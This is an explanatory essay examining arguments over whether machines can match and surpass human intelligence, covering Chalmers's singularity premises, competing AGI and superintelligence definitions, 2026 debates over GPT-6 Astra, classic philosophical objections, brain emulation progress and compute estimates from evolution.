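# Whether Machines Can Match and Surpass Human Intelligence

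## What the question is and how its terms are used

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether machines can match and surpass human intelligence since the first electronic computers. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing made the question testable by proposing to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a written conversation. For a long time afterwards, the argument was mostly about whether machines could match human intelligence in principle, because none came close. By 2026, it was also about particular products. AI systems were proving open conjectures in mathematics, and the heads of some technology companies had begun to announce that machines had reached human-level intelligence.

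People often treat three claims as one: that a machine can match human intelligence, that a machine can exceed it, and that once a machine exceeds it, far more intelligent machines will follow quickly. Someone can accept any of these without accepting the next. One person might think that engineers could copy a human brain in silicon, but that the copy would be exactly as clever as the original, with no obvious way to improve it. Another might expect machines to outdo the best human scientists by a modest margin and then improve slowly, because each gain is harder to achieve than the last. Evidence about one claim may also have little bearing on another. A program passing the bar exam is some evidence about whether machines can match people, but hardly any about how fast they would improve afterwards.

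### A ladder with three premises

The claim about rapid further progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes this passage at the start of his analysis in *The Singularity* (2010). Good's machine would have to easily beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiating. Because designing machines is also an intellectual activity, it would beat people at designing its successors too, and from this Good inferred an "intelligence explosion". His definition leaves open how anyone would get from a machine that equals people to one that far surpasses them.

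Chalmers put in the missing rungs. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs on three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
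3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Someone who denies equivalence holds that some part of human intellectual performance is beyond any machine people could build, or at least any they could build within centuries, which is how Chalmers reads "before long". Someone who denies extension has already granted a machine as good as the average person, and has to explain why engineers would then get stuck somewhere below the level of the best person. How hard that is to explain depends on how wide the gap is between an ordinary mind and a great one, since extension requires machines to cross all of it. Someone who denies only amplification accepts machines more intelligent than any human, but disputes that the next improvements come easily.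 Extension and amplification are both conditional, so a person who thinks human-level AI is impossible can accept both.

Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the argument nearly trivial. The qualification makes this an argument about capacities, so outlawing AI research tomorrow would not falsify any of the premises. The timing is also loose. "Soon after" means within decades, and an opponent may accept a step but dispute its speed. In 2010 Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, though he said he would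 be surprised if it arrived within three decades.

The scheme assumes that the intelligence of different systems can be compared on a single measure. Chalmers admits that people might question this and adopts it as a simplification. He also assumes that speed is separate from intelligence, so a machine that only thinks the same thoughts faster has not become more intelligent.

### What a behavioural measure leaves out

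Chalmers defines intelligence, for his argument, wholly in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. He chose this definition because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on their being wrong.

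The stipulation sets aside consciousness and understanding (grasping what one's own words mean). Even conclusive proof that machines outperform people on this measure would not show whether the machines feel anything.

A behavioural measure covers dispositions as well as actual outputs, so it differs from a test score. A student who has memorised last year's answers will produce the right outputs on last year's exam but has no disposition to answer this year's correctly. A critic can therefore fault a machine on purely behavioural grounds by showing that it fails when the questions change.

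### Which humans, and how many of them

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system far more capable than people across nearly all of them. The range of tasks a system can do is independent of how well it does them. The journalist George Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (the programs behind chatbots), by contrast, were general though barely articulate.

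Definitions vary widely, and much of the variation is in which humans the machines are compared with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the definitions that companies offer. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best person at each task, a random person, or some average of everybody.

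*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the terms more explicitly. It places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them. An ASI has to be superhuman at virtually all tasks, which rules out specialists such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The paper also compares ASI with organisations instead of individuals. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because without a fixed date the human standard would keep changing, and people could in theory meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

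The lower thresholds of the two schemes are nearly the same, since an average person and a median person are much alike. The upper thresholds are harder to compare because Chalmers measures one mind against another, while Genewein and colleagues measure a system against something the size of a research field.

Suppose a company builds a system that does any intellectual job as well as a competent specialist. It drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer and reads scans as well as a good radiologist, but the leading people in each field still do better. Has it surpassed human intelligence?

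| Bar | Compared with | Does the system clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI (Chalmers) | An average person | Yes |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person, on most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Yes against people in general; against those who do the work, it only draws level |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent person | Unclear |
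| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Anyone, in every intellectual activity, by a wide margin | No |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | No |

A system that is competent in every field, but outperformed by some human in each, is an unclear case of AI+. Its competence is broader than any person's, since nobody is a competent lawyer, radiologist and everything else. Whether it counts depends on how one adds up ability across fields, and assuming a single measure of intelligence hides that choice. Genewein and colleagues say such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

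If the company then ran a million well-coordinated copies of it at ten times human speed, no copy would be any cleverer, and on Chalmers's assumptions the extra speed would add no intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues include speed in their standard for ASI and allow a collective of millions of instances to count as one ASI. By that standard, the same software might become superintelligent if the company bought more computers.

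### How current systems learn

The systems in dispute in 2026 are mostly language models. A model here is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Training sets these values automatically. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

For a language model, the example is a passage of text and the right output is the next word. To continue "the capital of Mongolia is" correctly, a model needs some geography. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting words well requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that this knowledge makes possible abilities that nobody trained directly.

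In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than by copying examples. A person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Turing proposed the idea in the same 1950 paper as the Turing test, describing a "child machine" that a teacher would educate with rewards and punishments, as the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

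### Whether machines have already reached the human level

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who think it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The comment opens with Turing's test. According to Conffab's 2026 repost of the opening paragraphs, human judges in a March 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for people. The comment concludes, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. If that is right, human-level AI arrived at most sixteen years after Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it before 2040.

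Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, above all in unfamiliar conditions. High scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not establish such competence, they argued, because developers can train a model on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They added that similar outputs can come from quite different internal processes. In one comparison, people and language models often gave the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people frequently withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer with confidence even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

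The objection that a machine reaches human answers by an unhuman route has no force on a behavioural measure like Chalmers's. The objection that it stays confident where a careful person would hesitate does have force, because this is a difference in what the machine does. The critics could therefore drop their thesis about inner processes and rest their case on failures under unfamiliar conditions. Some of their evidence is now out of date, however. They wrote that language models struggle with long stretches of reasoning, and that models had solved open problems in mathematics by quickly recombining known techniques. Soon afterwards, Genewein and colleagues listed an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, in a form that a computer can check step by step, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two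 weeks.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive had named a definition or a test.

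The foundation ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels when it used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its best score with that software was 99.9%, compared with 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, where it had to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

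Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applied a stricter standard. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities and was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but a handful of such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything. They would not show that it falls short of the definition in Genewein and colleagues, which requires median performance on most tasks.

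## Whether a machine can do what a brain does

Disputes about Astra and its rivals turn on tests and definitions. One can also defend the equivalence premise, that there will be human-level AI before long, without pointing to any product. Brains already produce human-level intelligence, so an engineer who copied a brain closely enough would have produced it too. Chalmers sets this out as the emulation argument:

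1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it. A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. To emulate a machine is to simulate its inner workings in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a chemist would have to be about as good at chemistry as she is, but it would not have to say exactly what she would have said on a given morning.

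Chalmers supports the second premise from physics. A computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so if all else failed, engineers could emulate a brain by simulating its particles. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The fact that evolution produced brains also supports the equivalence premise, but Chalmers gave emulation the primary role in a 2012 reply to critics.

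A dualist can reject the first premise by holding that a nonphysical mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for nonphysical causes of behaviour and thinks engineers might be able to emulate any that exist. He does not regard the matter as settled. He finds it easier to answer critics who hold that intelligence needs a body or a culture, because engineers can put the emulation in a robot or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which takes more computing power but does not change the argument.

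### Gödel's theorem and unwritten rules

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a theorem in logic proves people superior to any computer. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a computer can prove every statement of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. A computer follows fixed rules, so the statements it proves are the theorems of some formal system, F.
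2. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such F, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F does not prove G, and G is therefore true.
3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the computer cannot. The same reasoning works against any computer, and none of them can match a human mathematician.

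The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove that conditional. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a simple textbook system, but this F has to capture everything a human mathematician would ever accept. Its axioms might fill a library, and nobody could tell by looking whether they led to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, was confident in his much smaller system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. People also contradict themselves, so a system that reproduced everything a real person asserts might well be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

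Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the brain does something no ordinary computer can do, not that the brain isn't a machine. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these are still physical processes. Chalmers points out that engineers could still build a device that uses them, since what he calls an AI need not be a computer. He gives the same answer to the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord, who also holds that people can do more than any ordinary computer.

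Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that programs built out of explicit rules would never achieve ordinary human competence. An experienced driver joining a motorway sees a gap and takes it, without consulting a list of rules. Anyone who tried to write down this skill as rules would need further rules about when each one applies, and then rules for applying those.

This was a good criticism of the AI research of Dreyfus's day, because programmers then were trying to write out expert knowledge by hand. It has much less force against a neural network, which gets its abilities from training. The network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about motorways. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works this way. An emulation would copy that system, whether or not anybody could put its skills into words.

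Lucas and Penrose predict that people can prove some theorems that computers cannot, and Dreyfus predicts that people can handle everyday situations that programs bungle. Because these predictions are about behaviour, they can be tested, and they bear directly on whether computers can match people.

### Behaviour without a mind

John Searle's 1980 objection accepts that a machine could behave as if it understood language. He imagines a man who reads no Chinese, shut in a room with an English rulebook. Slips of paper arrive with questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by shape, copies out the characters that the rulebook pairs with them and passes the result back. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, although he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program, however good its answers, is not enough for understanding.

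In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine with a table of every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine looks up a stored reply. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, though few people would call it intelligent. The table would be too large to fit in the universe, but the machine only has to be possible in principle for Block to show that intelligent behaviour can come from a process that isn't intelligent.

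Both objections are to the third premise, but they concern only whether the machine has a mind, so they don't refute the premise if intelligence is measured by behaviour, as Chalmers measures it. Block's machine is also unlike an emulation, which copies the brain's internal organisation as well as its answers. Chalmers holds that a system with the same organisation would have consciousness and understanding too. Searle replies that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a proof by a simulated mathematician would be a real proof, and that is enough when the question is whether machines can match human performance.

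### Learning human behaviour from examples

A program with human abilities might exist but be impossible to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition is a form of computation but argue that no engineer could obtain such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects pairs consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these samples she has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves appropriately in new situations. The standard is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. A program that chose at random would succeed with probability |B(s)|/|B|. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are appropriate,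 this is 1%. Dr. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Her method may also fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success does not shrink faster than that either. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and van Rooij and colleagues guarantee that a suitable program exists.

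They prove that even this problem is intractable. The proof starts from a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise not. That would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently. On the standard assumption that problems of this class have no efficient solution, this is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist.

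Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

The strings in the proof, however, have nothing to do with people, which *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies as the central flaw. The proof rules out a method that works on every source of data from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a person playing chess makes legal moves, which already excludes most of the sources that the theorem covers.

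Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines can already do. The same steps apply if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks have classified those photographs successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The networks succeed on photographs because their design suits the regularities in natural images, and no theorem excludes a design that suits the regularities in human behaviour.

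Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce output that no learner can predict from examples. But few people can run such an algorithm without pencil and paper, and if the data include their working, the learner's task may become much easier. Leaving out the working, or a secret key, would make prediction hopeless for reasons that have little to do with human intelligence. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

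His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AI. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, without establishing how great the difficulty is at the level of complexity people face. It has little bearing on emulation, because Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, while someone who scans a brain can also work from the mechanism.

### Whether anyone could model a mind

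Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject emulation. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being, so there will never be such a model for a computer to run. They are materialists, and do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

The technical part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player who keeps going wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 0.9, so they lose about 5% a round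 and head towards ruin. The average across all players is therefore a bad guide to any one player's future. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human minds and their surroundings are much more thoroughly non-ergodic and lack even the regularity of a gamble. Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data, and in their view the cases that call for intelligence never resemble it closely enough.

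They make three points against emulation. First, the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, but nobody has proved this. Second, applying the principle to a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Third, even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path that the brain might take, and would not predict an open environment.

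The last point concedes more than they seem to notice. One path of a human brain's activity is a person thinking. A colleague is intelligent even though nobody can predict what they will say next year. Similarly, a weather model cannot forecast next month's storms, but it generates realistic ones. Chalmers asks for approximate patterns of behaviour, which a simulation can supply without forecasting anything.

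Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will measure 10²⁶ particles. Researchers who build brain models do not try to; they model neurons and the connections between them. Whether that is enough detail is uncertain, and this is the strongest part of Landgrebe and Smith's case. Their argument that a model must capture the whole system is weaker. They observe that drugs and psychiatric illness disturb only part of the brain's workings yet can badly impair it. But many people have small strokes without noticing, so the brain evidently tolerates some kinds of inaccuracy and not others.

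Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material that was not in their training. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against this, but only for closed worlds, and Landgrebe and Smith mean open ones.

### How much computation a brain performs

The computer also needs enough computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) examined four ways of estimating how much is needed and consulted more than 30 experts. Computing power is measured here in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic step by a computer.

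The most direct method is to count the brain's signals. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect each other. A neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce what each signal does, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in total. The range is wide mostly because neuroscientists do not know the average firing rate precisely, or how much of the chemistry inside a synapse matters for what the brain accomplishes.

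Another method takes a part of the nervous system whose work programs can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computation those programs use to the whole brain. The remaining two methods start from the brain's energy use, which physically limits how much it can compute, and from the rate at which its parts communicate. According to the summary by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He puts the chance that this takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

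Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI chip of 2025, performs somewhat more than 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, so a single chip exceeds Carlsmith's central figure. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take just under fifty chips, and 10²¹ just under half a million. Companies already own that many, so a lack of speed is unlikely to be what keeps machines below the human level. However, all these figures assume the right software, and people could have fast enough chips without knowing how to write it.

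Carlsmith's figures are for matching what the brain can do, by whatever means. An emulation must also track the biology, which requires more memory. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra chip can handle the computation but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same memory per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Those chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to stay synchronized. Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to emulating brains of mammalian size.

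### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. A simulation need only match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must match them for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent a plausible story if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

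Building one requires a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a model that combines the two. The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A map of the male's whole central nervous system followed in September 2026. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives its neuron count as about 166,700.

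In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a female fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, and none of the movement is a recording. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly cannot learn or form a memory. Such crude neurons still produce recognisable behaviour, which suggests that the wiring carries a good deal of the information. But walking and grooming are largely routine for a fly, and are among the behaviours that depend least on learning.

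A group at the Janelia research campus in Virginia has made a more thorough comparison. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the group had earlier combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with machine learning and had the network detect moving objects in videos. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with recordings from live flies. In November 2026 the group presented a model that extends the method to movement, linking each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, a set of neurons running down from the brain became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Artificially activating the same neurons made the digital fly turn. These comparisons test the model's internal workings, which distinguish an emulation from an animation that only looks right.

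Many of the demonstrations that spread online after the September release would fail such a test. Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, including a fly brain that appeared to play a video game. Most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the game demonstration said it was overtrained on one music track and did not work on others.

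A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, yet four decades later models of it reproduce only basic behaviours. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or which chemicals alter their responses. Recordings could supply some of this, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and for the worm the figure is about half. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* nevertheless suggests that researchers could model brains with under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less per project.

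Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons a further $7–21 billion. Better AI tracing has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording brain activity is harder to scale than mapping, because researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain but have to observe a living one as it works.

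None of this refutes Chalmers's second premise, which allows centuries. In his 2012 reply, he gave a rough timetable: individual cells, their connections and their capacity to change by 2100, the remaining relevant structure of the brain by 2200, and the body and its surroundings by 2300. The fly models of 2026 have the connections and a simple body, but their cells are crude, and in Eon's model the connections cannot change.

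## What evolution shows about building intelligence

Emulation would copy a finished brain. Engineers might instead copy, or improve on, the process that produced brains in the first place. Natural selection turned simple nervous systems into human ones without any plan or understanding, so people, who can plan, might do the same much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1976 and compared intelligence to flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Chalmers offers the argument as a second defence of his equivalence premise:

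1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.

Critics might reply that evolution had supernatural help, extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to make clear which one each critic must deny. Those who believe in supernatural help or extraordinary luck will reject premise 1, and those who think the history was too complicated will reject premise 2.

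The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Evolution also produced mosquitoes, but no engineer can build a flying machine of that size that finds its own fuel and makes copies of itself. An example in nature proves that something is possible, but people may still lack the knowledge or resources to make it. The argument needs some estimate of how hard the job is to get from "possible" to "before long".

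### Two versions of the argument

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two ways of filling this gap. Both assume that producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, roughly meaning that a path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would eventually produce something as intelligent as people. This assumption could be false even though intelligence evolved on Earth, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, however unlikely that was. We will assume for now that it is true.

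The argument from problem difficulty adds two premises. The first is that if evolution could find intelligence without much luck, then building it is not extremely difficult for engineers. The second is that engineers will before long solve a problem that is not extremely difficult. This version does not specify what method they will use.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms concerns one method, which is to keep a population of candidate programs, score each one, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much selection within a human timescale as natural selection did over the whole history of brains.

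Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument from problem difficulty makes a claim about engineers that needs support from outside evolution, such as a good record of solving similar problems. This is awkward because someone with enough confidence in AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument. The argument is most useful to people with moderate confidence in engineers, who think engineers can probably beat a blind search but not solve problems that are extremely hard for it.

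### The cost of replaying evolution

The premise about computing speed is easier to check, because one can estimate how much computation a replay would take. Shulman and Bostrom first narrow the estimate to the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They leave out the chemistry that powers cells, which may account for much of the selection in the Earth's history, because computers run on electricity and engineers do not have to reinvent it. To score a candidate, an evolutionary algorithm probably has to run its brain, so the computation needed depends on the number of neurons.

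About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives a total of 10²⁵. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, and their neurons made up less than a ten-millionth of that total.

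Replaying a billion years in one year means running everything a billion times faster than life. The computer therefore needs a speed of

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (FLOP per second to simulate one neuron)

The last factor depends on how much of a neuron's biology the simulation includes. The table shows the calculation for each option that Shulman and Bostrom list. Its last column is the speed multiplied by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

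| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

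Shulman and Bostrom give the range of computing speeds as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴. To get 10³¹, a computer would have to simulate a neuron for one second with a thousandth of an operation.

The error does not undermine their conclusion that brute force will not work any time soon. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, only just reaching 10³¹ FLOP per second. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

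Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate to work out how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her biological reference points, the "evolution anchor", is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

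Cotra's figure looks different from Shulman and Bostrom's partly because hers is a total amount of computation and theirs is a rate. In the same units, hers falls just below the bottom of their corrected range. At that end of the range, both calculations assume that the world's animals together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom's range extends ten orders of magnitude higher because they allow that the fine biology of each neuron may matter, whereas Cotra assumes throughout that a neuron takes little compute to simulate.

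Neither calculation includes the animals' surroundings. Evolution already had a physically realistic world, but a programmer would have to simulate one. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several estimates of the computation this would add. Nuño Sempere's range from 5 × 10²⁷ operations to 4 × 10²⁹ or more, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Another critic's estimate, for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, is 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt's own upper bound, based on energy use instead of neuron counts, is about 2 × 10⁴⁰, not far from Cotra's figure.

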